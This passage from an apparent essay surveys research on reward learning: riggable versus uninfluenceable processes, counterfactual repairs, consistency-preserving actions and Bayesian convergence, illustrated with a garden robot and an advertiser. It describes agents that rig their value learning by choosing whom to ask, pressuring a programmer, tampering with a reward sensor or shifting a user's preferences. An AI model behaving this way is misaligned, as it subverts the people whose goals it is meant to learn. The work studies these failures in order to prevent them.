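The last step holds because the agent's beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might see, equal its prior beliefs. This average doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent can't push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

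The converse fails when the parents answer independently. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of R_B while this environment is still possible, so η must give R_B probability 1 there. A child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain of R_D while it is still possible, so η must also give R_D probability 1 there, which is impossible.

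### Equal averages and opposite conclusions

An agent can abuse a process that is only unriggable. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 if white wins, and on tails, it plays black and its reward is 1 minus white's. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The process is unriggable because each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent swaps them. But the agent swaps them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

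The swap reverses what the agent learns from each result of the toss, and the two reversals cancel out on average. Commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey likens unriggability to a treatment in a medical trial whose average effect is zero, and uninfluenceability to one that has no effect on any individual patient.

The garden robot could do something similar without anyone to ask. *Uninfluenceable agents* warns that an agent may randomise its preferences as a kind of artificial learning when real learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose p = 0.5 on the last day of the season, and a flaw in the learning rule lets a coin toss count as the owner's answer. The average of p after the toss is still 0.5, so the robot expects to earn 0.8, just as it would from a truthful answer. But the coin is unrelated to what the owner wants. Replanting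 earns 0 on average, so a robot that replants after half of the tosses and waters after the rest actually averages 0.3, which is less than it would earn by watering without tossing the coin.

This kind of unriggability is also fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the parent example is unriggable only if the two environments in which the parents disagree have exactly the same probability. Suppose the child finds its father's diary, which shows that he will say "doctor". Asking him is now worth 1, while asking the mother is still worth 5.5, so the child can steer its learning again. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the child would have learned from the diary what both would say.

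Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct a second process, with its own set of environments and prior, that is uninfluenceable. The agent's observations have the same probabilities in both processes, and each complete history has the same average reward function, so the same policies are optimal. The new set can always consist of all deterministic environments, those in which nothing is left to chance.

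*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, as it would if the parents answered independently, but now the answer reveals the ghost's opinion, which was fixed before the child asked.

Armstrong and colleagues give a construction without ghosts, but its reward functions are odd. When both parents would say "banker", the reward function is 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D, worth 14.5. When they would disagree, it is 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D, worth 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from its mother can't tell these cases apart, so it averages them and gets R_B, worth 10. The theorem therefore shows that the agent behaves as if it were learning some fact about the world, but not that this fact is related to what the designers wanted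 it to learn.

### A loss under every candidate

A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the agent's reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Whom the child asks | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Reward function it adopts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
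| Father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

Asking the father is better under either reward function. But the child scores each choice by the reward function it will have after asking, which gives 9 for the mother and 1 for the father, so it asks the mother. This differs from giving up reward to gain information, because the child already knows how each parent will answer.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. For every riggable process, some replacement of the reward functions that preserves their mixtures makes the best policy accept one. A riggable agent doesn't always waste reward, though. Without the extra penalty for asking the mother, for example, the child would still rig its learning but lose nothing under either reward function. The designers can't rely on this, because it depends on the particular rewards rather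 than on how the agent learns.

### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a repair that works for any learning process. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write its own and put it in the envelope. If the instruction is to maximise the one that would have been there had nobody turned the agent on, writing a new one achieves nothing. To apply this idea, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define

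η(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) ρ(R | h)

Here η is the probability that the original process would have arrived at R in environment μ if the agent had followed the default policy π₀. Since η depends only on the environment, the new process is uninfluenceable. The agent's goal depends on what would have happened under π₀, whatever policy it actually follows.

An experiment compared the repaired process with the original in a small grid. The agent starts one step south of some money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step north of a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Its father is one step to the west and its mother two steps to the east. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the standard agent gives each reward function probability one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct reward function is the one she would name. Both agents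 learned by trial and error over 1,000 training runs for each prior, and the table lists the values of the resulting policies.

| The agent's prior | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| They answer independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
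| They agree, with either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its rule counts only answers it has actually received. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and saves four moves. In the second row, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither. It takes the money and credits itself with half of 10, although the money is worth nothing according to the mother's answer. When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer, and it goes to the wrong place whenever its mother would have disagreed.

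The third row favours the counterfactual agent partly by definition, because Armstrong and colleagues count the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted instead. The repair stops the agent from choosing whose answer counts, but the designers must still choose well. The second row is stronger evidence, because the standard agent fails there whichever parent's answer counts.

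*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies another problem. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the default policy. For example, if the garden robot's default is to stand still and wait for instructions, a shout provoked by its digging may not count. The agent may also still have an incentive to get information by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user by force. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle much of it in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

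### Facts about what people want

Someone has to write the table η for an uninfluenceable process. For an agent that learns the intended reward function directly, this again means the designers must supply the likelihood. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that if they assume people's answers are noisily rational, the model won't describe answers that the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual repair avoids this problem when the agent can learn what causes people's answers and the same causes would operate under the default policy.

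A discussion in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* shows how easily designers can mistake a riggable process for ordinary Bayesian learning. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing what it is. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion that an agent with an optimal policy for such a game won't rig its learning relative to the game's prior. According to the reply, this holds for facts the agent can't influence, but having a prior and an update rule isn't enough to prevent rigging. An agent that starts out evenly split between cake and death and updates on whatever its programmer says has both, and it can still pressure the programmer to say "death".

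Even a correct Bayesian update can lead to similar behaviour if the likelihood is wrong. In the essay's example, a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would want it after being forced to take it. An agent that assumes people know their own reward function has to explain both reactions, and may conclude that the person's one fixed reward function favours no heroin if they are asked first and heroin if it is forced on them. Forcing it on them then looks like a way to satisfy their wishes. The agent has attributed the wrong reward function to the person, even though it hasn't manipulated its beliefs about that function.

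*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person has one fixed reward function. In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. He objects at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at 100. If the system scores each step by his preferences at the time, the best policy over more than two steps is to always show him conspiracy theories. Scoring every step by his initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one.

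Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings only inaction is optimal. Requiring uninfluenceability doesn't determine which preferences to use. Designers could define η by Bob's initial preferences or by those he would have had under some default policy, and both definitions give the agent a fixed target, though the targets may differ.

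### Motivated value selection

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gave the problem of agents steering their own learning the name "motivated value selection". An agent might choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions and ambiguous words. Armstrong illustrates the incentive with a cake-or-death agent, which can bake one cake or cause three deaths and doesn't know which it should value. If it scores later actions by its later beliefs, it has no reason to refuse an answer it can't predict. But if it can predict that the programmer will say "cake", it will choose not to ask. Asking would score 1, for one cake, whereas not asking would leave it evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death, so it would cause three deaths and score 1.5.

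Ordinary beliefs about facts don't behave like this, because a Bayesian who knows what the evidence will show has already taken it into account. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate u and every action a, the probability that the agent expects to give u after taking a must equal its present probability:

E[P(u | a)] = P(u)

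Satisfying the equation isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy item or one of a hard item, and will learn which item is easy before it acts. With its values evenly split, it expects to make the easy item and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It also knows that if it asks, a reliable source will say that the hard item is the right one to value, which would lower its score to 1. It therefore avoids asking. Yet the equation holds, because the probability that cake is the right value is 0.5 whether or not the agent asks.

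The answer does change what the agent would believe given a particular fact. If cake turns out to be the easy one, asking lowers the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact f:

E[P(u | f, a)] = P(u | f)

An agent that meets this condition gains nothing by staying ignorant, since it already expects to make the hard one. The condition also rules out the swap in the chess example, because if the coin lands heads, swapping lowers the probability of white's reward function from 1 to 0. Armstrong concedes that the condition may be too strong to be useful and that it's unclear how to build an agent that satisfies it.

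He also offers a design that compensates the agent for changes in its values. When a signal switches the agent from utility u to utility v, its new score is v, minus what it expected to get from v after switching, plus what it would have expected from u if a rare fault had blocked the signal. Switching leaves its expected score unchanged, so the agent has no reason to seek or resist the signal. But it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present utility.

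### Consistency-preserving actions

Everitt and Hutter turn conservation of expected ethics into a test that an agent can apply to its own actions. Their agent could tamper with its reward sensor and then learn from the false readings. It has two ways to predict the reward r in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report r, which takes any tampering into account. C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidate utility functions that assign r to s. An action is consistency-preserving if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

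In one example, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to u₁, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to u₂, under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without the test, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. This reading rules out u₁, so the agent becomes certain of u₂ and scores 1. The test forbids this action because the sensor is certain to report 1, while the agent gives only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1.

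For any action that passes, the expected posterior equals the prior. Averaging the posterior of u over the rewards the agent expects to see gives

Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = Σᵣ C(u) C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The first step uses Bayes' rule, the second cancels B(r | s) against C(r | s), and the third holds because the reward probabilities add up to 1. The value of an action then depends only on the states it leads to, weighted by the agent's prior over the candidates. Losing honestly has value 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and the neutral position has value 0, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

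In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. The agent that used the test chose only from actions that passed it, and under most settings these all led to states with a working sensor.

An action can pass the test even when the sensor is faulty. Suppose the garden robot has p = 0.5 and a fault reverses the sign of every rating. After replanting, the sensor reports 1 or −1 with equal probability, as the candidates predict. The action passes, and the robot becomes certain of the wrong utility function. Like the chess swap, the fault reverses what the robot learns but leaves the average unchanged. At p = 0.9 the test would detect the fault, because the sensor would report 1 with probability 0.1 while the candidates predict 0.9.

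To show that their agent learns the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter must therefore also assume that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Their theorem shows that the agent has no motive to interfere, and the assumption rules out other causes of false readings. They admit that the agent might still damage its sensor by accident, or that someone else might tamper with it.

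### Meeting the conditions without learning

None of these conditions requires an agent to gather evidence. Suppose the garden robot gets honest ratings and has p = 0.5. If it replants, p goes to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected value of p is still 0.5. If it waters, p stays at 0.5. Both jobs satisfy conservation of expected ethics and are consistency-preserving. The variance of p after the rating is 0.25 if the robot replants and 0 if it waters, but the conditions constrain only the average. A robot that waters for a thousand days satisfies the conditions every day and still can't tell U1 from U2.

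Everitt and Hutter's chess agent does the same. Both candidate utility functions predict a reward of 0 in the neutral position, so the agent's probabilities for them stay at 2/3 and 1/3. It hasn't fooled itself, but it has learned nothing about whether its principal wants it to lose.

Uninfluenceability doesn't guarantee that the agent can identify the intended utility function either. The table η may assign different utility functions to two environments that produce the same observations under every policy open to the agent. The agent can then neither steer nor improve its beliefs about which of the two it is in. The counterfactual repair has the same limit, because the robot may have no way to discover what the owner would have said under the default policy.

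Armstrong suggests that designers might want an agent, at least at first, to seek out its values more actively than it would just to make better decisions. But he warns that the agent might then avoid people it expects to contradict what it has already heard. For example, if the garden robot earned a bonus for being certain, it would have a reason to avoid the owner after hearing her brother say yes.

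## Whether beliefs settle on the truth in the long run

A robot that can't influence what it learns may still never learn what its owner wants. Its beliefs will settle eventually, but possibly with U1 and U2 both still possible. Whether they reach the truth depends on how much evidence the robot collects over its whole life that fits one candidate better than the other.

### Adding up the evidence

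If we divide the posterior probability of U1 by that of U2, the rescaling in Bayes' rule cancels, and taking logarithms turns the remaining products into a sum:

log [P(U1 | e) / P(U2 | e)] = log [P(U1) / P(U2)] + Σₜ log [P(rₜ | xₜ, U1) / P(rₜ | xₜ, U2)]

Here xₜ is the job on day t and rₜ is its rating. The log posterior odds on the left equal the log prior odds plus one log likelihood ratio for each rating. The choice of job adds no term because the robot bases it on what it has already seen, and given the same past it would choose the same job whichever utility function was intended. But the job determines how much the robot can learn from that day's rating.

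A rating of watering adds log 1 = 0 to the log odds of U1 over U2, because both predict it equally well. Suppose the owner gets one in ten ratings of replanting wrong, writing −1 for 1 or the reverse. Each rating of replanting then moves the log odds up or down by log 9, or about 2.2. If U1 is intended, nine in ten of these moves are upwards, so the average gain is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76. Ten such ratings raise the expected log odds from 0 to 17.6, which corresponds to odds of about 40 million to one.

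This average gain is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two candidates give every rating the same probability. Evidence therefore never favours the wrong candidate on average. But the total gain can stay finite even if it grows every day.

Suppose the robot replants only a share s of the garden, and the owner's average rating differs by 2s between U1 and U2, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The average gain is then 2s². If the robot starts with the whole garden and halves the share every day, the gains add up to 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …), or about 2.7. A robot that began at even odds has about one chance in eight of ending up with the wrong candidate in the lead, and later observations will not correct this. If the share shrinks more slowly, as 1/√t on day t, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without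 limit, so the robot learns the truth. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on long-run Bayesian learning, discusses a theorem of Kakutani by which these are the only two cases for independent observations.

### Why beliefs always settle

A correct Bayesian expects its posterior to equal its present belief on average, whatever it does next. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and the property forces the beliefs to converge. Let p₀ be the present value of p and p_T its value after T more days. Each day's change averages zero given the past, so the changes are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up:

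E[(p₁ − p₀)²] + … + E[(p_T − p_{T−1})²] = E[(p_T − p₀)²] ≤ p₀(1 − p₀)

The inequality holds because a number between 0 and 1 with a given average varies most when it is always 0 or 1. If p₀ is 0.5, the expected squared changes in p add up to at most 0.25 over the robot's whole life, so p can't keep swinging back and forth. By Doob's martingale convergence theorem, p approaches some limit with probability one. This probability is based on the robot's own beliefs, but since the robot gives each candidate a positive prior, the result also holds whichever candidate is the intended one.

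The limit can be any number from 0 to 1. A robot that only waters has reached its limit of 0.5 by the first evening.

Misleading evidence is a smaller danger than missing evidence. If U1 is intended, the likelihood ratio of U2 to U1 averages 1 at every stage, so the chance that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. A robot that starts at even odds therefore has at most one chance in 99 of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the wrong candidate. This bound and the convergence result assume that the likelihood describes the owner correctly.

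### When the inputs vary by themselves

Learning goes well when informative situations keep arising regardless of what the learner believes. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, prove this for a learner that watches someone solve a series of decision problems. Each problem has its own circumstances u, such as prices or limits on the options. The person picks the best available decision according to a fixed list of weights θ, which the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees that decision with some noise. In a second version of the model, the noise affects the person's weights before she decides.

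As the number of observed decisions grows, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the true θ tends to 1. The theorem has four assumptions. First, for every wrong θ, the next problem must have a positive probability of being one where θ and the truth lead to different decisions. Second, different decisions must produce different distributions of observations. Third, near the truth, small changes in θ must have only small effects on the observations in almost every problem. Fourth, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. The first two assumptions ensure that the average log likelihood ratio favours the truth over every rival.

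Suppose the price of water varies randomly between 0 and 1 each day, and the owner waters whenever a green lawn is worth more to her than the water. On a day when the price is 0.3, the robot learns only whether the lawn is worth more than 0.3 to her. More days at that price would add nothing, but different prices rule out different values. After 99 random prices, if she makes no mistakes, the gap between the highest price she accepted and the lowest she refused is about 0.02 on average. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, credible regions (sets that contain θ with a stated posterior probability) also shrank as decisions accumulated, and they contained the true θ about as often as the stated probability implied.

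The theorem assumes that the circumstances, which for the garden robot are its jobs, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the thousandth is as likely to be informative as the first. A fixed rotation would keep including replanting, the informative job. But if the robot chooses its own jobs, the chance of replanting may fall to zero as soon as it prefers to water, and the first assumption then fails.

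Even with ideal data, the decisions leave the scale of θ open, so Chan and colleagues fix its length at 1.

### Accurate predictions about the path taken

The robot stuck between U1 and U2 predicts its ratings perfectly. A theorem proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 explains why this is normal. Suppose two observers with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, and the second gives positive probability to every event that the first does. Then, with probability one by the first observer's beliefs, the second's forecasts of the whole future approach the first's, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero.

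QuantEcon illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One observer starts out expecting about 11 per cent heads and the other about 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. Their forecasts of the whole future are further apart, with a distance of 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover a coin with a fixed bias, since a continuous prior gives any exact bias probability zero, but the forecasts still merge by a related theorem.)

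In the garden, the theorem's first observer is someone who knows that U1 is intended, and the second is the robot. Because the robot gave U1 a prior of 0.45, it considers every event at least 0.45 times as probable as the first observer does, so its forecasts must approach the first observer's.

We can calculate how much surprise the robot has left. If U1 is intended and the owner makes no mistakes, the robot's prior probability for her whole series of ratings is at least 0.45, so the surprises over its whole life can add up to at most log₂(1/0.45) = 1.15 bits. The first rating of watering had probability 0.9 and accounted for 0.15 bits. The remaining bit distinguishes U1 from U2, and the robot will receive it only if it replants.

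In this theorem, the stream is what the robot sees while following its own policy. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an agent that learns in this sense comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes, because it gets no evidence about them. *Exploration Potential* (2016) adds that such an agent may not even learn to predict the value of the best policy. At p = 0.5, the garden robot correctly predicts 0.6 for watering but expects 0 on average from replanting, which is worth 1 if U1 is intended.

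### A replanting that the robot can undo

So far the robot has had a strong reason not to experiment, because a bad replanting could ruin the garden. Now suppose it can restore the lawn overnight without penalty. Replanting still earns 1 or −1 on the day, and the robot learns from an honest rating which kind of owner it has. It works indefinitely, with a discount factor d below 1.

If U1 is intended, trying replanting gains 0.4 today and, since the robot will continue, 0.4 on every later day. The total is 0.4 / (1 − d). If U2 is intended, the robot loses 1.6 today and goes back to watering. Trying is therefore worthwhile if

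p × 0.4 / (1 − d) > (1 − p) × 1.6

which rearranges to

p > 1.6(1 − d) / (2 − 1.6d)

| Discount factor d | Smallest p at which trying pays |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.286 |
| 0.99 | 0.038 |

With d = 0, the robot cares only about today, and the threshold is 0.8, the value of p at which replanting became the best job for a single day. A higher d lowers the threshold, but it stays above zero for every d below 1. When p is below the threshold, the robot waters, and its beliefs never change again.

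A robot with d = 0.75 and p = 0.4 waters forever. By its own beliefs, four in ten such owners would have loved a replanted garden, and it will never find out whether its owner is one of them. Its decision is still the best available to it. A robot that started with p = 0.6 would replant on the first day and learn the truth. The two robots could have the same owner and the same likelihood and never agree, because they see different evidence. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to them, since it requires both observers to see the same stream of evidence.

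Mistaken ratings can also stop the learning after it has begun. Let d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, and suppose again that the owner makes a mistake in one rating of replanting in ten. Trying is still worthwhile, but if the first rating is −1, p falls to 0.1 and the robot gives up for good, because it gets no more evidence about replanting once it stops. If the first rating is 1, p rises to 0.9 and the robot replants again. It continues until the ratings of −1 outnumber the ratings of 1. When U1 is intended, this happens with probability 1/9, and an owner who would love replanting gets a watered lawn forever. When U2 is intended, the robot always gives up sooner or later, because it keeps collecting evidence for as long as it replants. Its only permanent mistake is therefore to avoid a job that the owner would love.

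### From shop prices to optimal control

Economists encountered this problem when studying pricing. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), a seller doesn't know how demand depends on price and learns about a price only by charging it. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that the seller's problem is often like a two-armed bandit. The best policy is to try out prices and then settle on one, which has a positive probability of being the wrong one.

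Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, treated the question much more generally. Their agent discounts the future and may give up some reward now for information useful later. Under general conditions its beliefs converge, but in some problems they don't become concentrated on the truth, even under the best policy. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, showed with few assumptions about the form of the prior that both beliefs and actions converge when the outcome is a linear function of the action.

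However, an agent can often achieve complete learning with almost no loss of expected utility. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) proved that some policy arbitrarily close to optimal always learns every identified parameter, while other near-optimal policies behave very differently in the long run. The garden example shows how this can happen. At d = 0.75 and p = 0.3, trying replanting today lowers expected utility by 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.64. If the robot instead commits to trying it in 20 days, it will certainly learn the truth, and the expected loss, as valued today, is 0.64 × 0.75²⁰, or about 0.002. But on the twentieth day the loss will again be 0.64, and a robot free to reconsider will put off the experiment.

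### An advertiser that never learns its returns

The garden robot can stop learning because its only informative job is quite different from the one it prefers. An agent that can change its action by any amount, and adjusts it slightly after every observation, gets some evidence from even small adjustments. Two papers of December 2026 show that this evidence is usually not enough for its beliefs to settle on the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies agents that follow a fixed rule, and the second part studies agents that plan ahead.

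In every period the agent chooses an action x from an interval and observes an outcome

y = α + βx + ε

where ε is random noise with a standard normal distribution. The agent doesn't know the intercept α or the slope β. It starts with a normal prior over both, knows that the model has this form, and updates by Bayes' rule. In one example, x is how far a firm shifts its advertising campaign and y is sales. The firm's payoff is y − x²/2, so if it knew β it would choose x = β.

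Two different actions, each repeated often enough, would reveal both numbers. A single action x, however often repeated, reveals only the sum α + βx. The agent's precision about the slope, V, is one divided by the variance of its belief about β, and it grows according to

Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + Dₜ² × Aₜ / (Aₜ + 1)

Dₜ is the gap between the next action and the average of the past ones, and Aₜ is the number of observations so far, counting the prior as some number of observations. An action equal to the average adds nothing to V. Kaji and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates always converge, and do so to the truth exactly when V grows without limit. If V stays finite, the final estimate of the slope is wrong with probability one, although the agent correctly predicts the average outcome of the action it settles on.

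Suppose α and β are both 1, but the firm believes that α is 1.25 and β is 0.5. It chooses x = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. True average sales are also 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the firm has no reason to revise its beliefs, even though it overestimates what it would sell without advertising and underestimates the effect of advertising. Such a pairing of belief and action is called a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This example has a curve of these equilibria, on which an estimated slope b is paired with an estimated intercept of α + βb − b².

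The firm keeps changing its action because noise keeps changing its estimates, and one might expect these changes to reveal the truth in time. But an action close to the average provides little evidence about the slope, so it changes the estimated slope only slightly, and the next action changes only slightly too. When the action depends only on the estimated slope, the gap follows approximately

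Dₜ₊₁ ≈ Dₜ × (1 + c εₜ₊₁ / Vₜ)

where c measures how strongly the action responds to the estimate. The factor in brackets has an average of 1, but repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink a number. For example, if the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one of each leaves only 0.75 of the original gap. As V grows, the factor gets closer to 1 and the shrinking slows down, so it isn't obvious that the gaps vanish quickly enough to keep V finite. Kaji and colleagues prove that they do for almost every true value at which the rule is smooth and responds to changes in the slope estimate that leave the predicted outcome unchanged.

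They also simulated 2,000 advertisers that considered only the current period. All had the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in the noise they observed. After 5,000 periods, their estimates had almost stopped changing and lay close to the curve of equilibria. The estimated intercept was too high in 56 per cent of cases and too low in 44 per cent.

The argument depends on how the agent responds to undetectable changes in the slope. An agent that always sets its predicted outcome equal to a target has no reason to act differently if its slope estimate changes but the predicted outcome doesn't. The factor in brackets then loses its random part, the gaps shrink more slowly, and the small corrections can reveal the slope. Kaji and colleagues prove that the agent learns the truth with probability close to one in an example where it starts out fairly sure of roughly the right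 values.

### Why planning ahead does not help

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that, at every fixed discount factor δ below 1, planning ahead isn't enough to guarantee that an agent's beliefs settle on the truth. Planning ahead might lead the agent to vary its actions deliberately, because it knows that experiments will improve its later decisions, but the result holds even so.

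A rough calculation for the advertiser shows why. Suppose its best action for the current period equals its past average, and it considers moving away by D. This lowers its present payoff by D²/2. The experiment raises the precision from V to about V + D², which lowers the variance of the slope from 1/V by about D²/V². Uncertainty about the slope reduces the firm's average payoff per period by half of that variance, so the experiment gains about D²/(2V²) in every later period. The discounted total is

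(δ / (1 − δ)) × D² / (2V²)

For small experiments, the cost and the gain are both proportional to D², so the firm can't make an unprofitable experiment profitable by shrinking it. Making it larger doesn't help either, because the gain then rises more slowly than D². The experiment is worth its cost only while V is below √(δ / (1 − δ)), which is 3 for δ = 0.9 and about 10 for δ = 0.99. So even the more patient firm loses its reason to experiment when the standard deviation of its belief about the slope is still about 0.3.

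This idea was hard to prove because the best action might jump when beliefs change slightly, while the results of Part I require smooth rules. Kaji and colleagues show that, near a sufficiently precise belief, every optimal action is very close to the action chosen by some smooth rule. The two actions differ by at most a multiple of the square of the current action gap plus the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome. This difference is too small to stop the gaps from shrinking, so the optimal policy has the same limits as the smooth rule.

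Their main theorem covers every normal prior with some uncertainty about both numbers, every δ below 1 and every optimal policy. For almost every regular value of (α, β), the agent's slope estimate converges to a wrong number with probability one. A value is regular if an agent that knew it would have a single best action, and that action meets some mild conditions. If the action is inside the interval, the payoff must curve downwards there and the average outcome must affect the payoff. If the action is at an end, the payoff must still be rising towards that end. In the advertising example, every value is regular unless β exactly equals one of the two ends. An optimising firm therefore knows from the start that it will never learn its true returns.

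The firm's final estimate of the slope can be wrong by a little or a lot. Its final belief is a normal distribution with some variance left, so the firm remains uncertain, and if its prior was reasonable, the true slope will usually lie within a standard deviation or two of the estimate. A second theorem shows that larger errors can persist. If the agent starts with a sufficiently concentrated prior near a regular equilibrium where the slope is wrong, its beliefs stay near that equilibrium with probability as close to one as we like. Designers run this risk when they give an agent a confident but mistaken prior.

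The simulations followed 256 firms for 1,000 periods, with α and the true slope β both equal to 1. When the prior for the slope was centred on 0.5, the median estimate at the end was 0.53. When it was centred on 1.5, the median was 1.36. A firm acting on the first median loses about 0.11 per period, and a firm acting on the second loses about 0.06, out of the 0.5 that the best campaign would add. From a third prior, centred on −0.75, some firms stopped near a wrong slope and others kept learning. The pattern was similar for a seller setting prices and a central bank controlling inflation. The seller's true slope was −1, and the medians were −1.57 and −0.66. For the central bank, the medians were −1.55 and −0.82.

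These agents were quite impatient, with δ = 0.6. By the rough calculation above, deliberate experiments stop being worthwhile once precision reaches about 1.2, and the first two advertising priors already had a precision of 4. More patient firms would probably end up closer to the truth, but the theorem rules out their reaching it.

### Infinite patience

The result changes for an infinitely patient agent, which judges a policy by the limit of its payoff as δ approaches 1. Kaji and colleagues prove that a policy is then as good as knowing the truth if and only if its total regret over T periods grows more slowly than T. If total regret is √T, for example, it reaches 1,000 after a million periods, an average of 0.001 per period, and that average approaches zero as T increases. A policy that learns the true values and moves towards the best action meets this condition, so complete learning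 can be optimal for this agent. For any δ below 1, a policy with a positive chance of learning the truth at regular values can't be optimal.

Much of the literature on learning algorithms judges them by whether their regret grows more slowly than the time horizon T, so algorithms built to keep exploring can have excellent guarantees and still be suboptimal for an agent that discounts future rewards. Another weakness of this long-run standard is that a finite loss, such as a thousand bad days at the beginning, doesn't change the limiting average.

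In the garden, the threshold 1.6(1 − d) / (2 − 1.6d) approaches zero as d approaches 1, so it disappears in the limit of infinite patience. For a fixed d, a garden robot with p above the threshold learns the truth from one honest rating, while the advertiser never learns its slope exactly. The robot's experiment completely separates its two candidates, but the advertiser has infinitely many candidates and gains less from telling two of them apart the closer they are.

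### From an unknown outcome to an unknown utility

Kaji and colleagues' agent knows its payoff function but is uncertain how outcomes respond to its actions, whereas a value learner is uncertain about the payoff function itself. To apply the theorem to a value learner, we can let x be the share of the garden the robot replants and y the owner's rating. The robot then maximises the expected rating minus a known penalty for digging.

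The claim that learning fails with probability one depends on several assumptions. The ratings must equal the owner's utility plus independent, normally distributed errors of known size, so that they are right on average. Her utility before the cost of digging must be linear in x and must not change over time. The robot must know all this, start with a normal prior over the intercept and the slope, and discount the future at a fixed rate. The owner must also rate honestly instead of trying to influence what the robot does next. Real owners will violate some of these assumptions.

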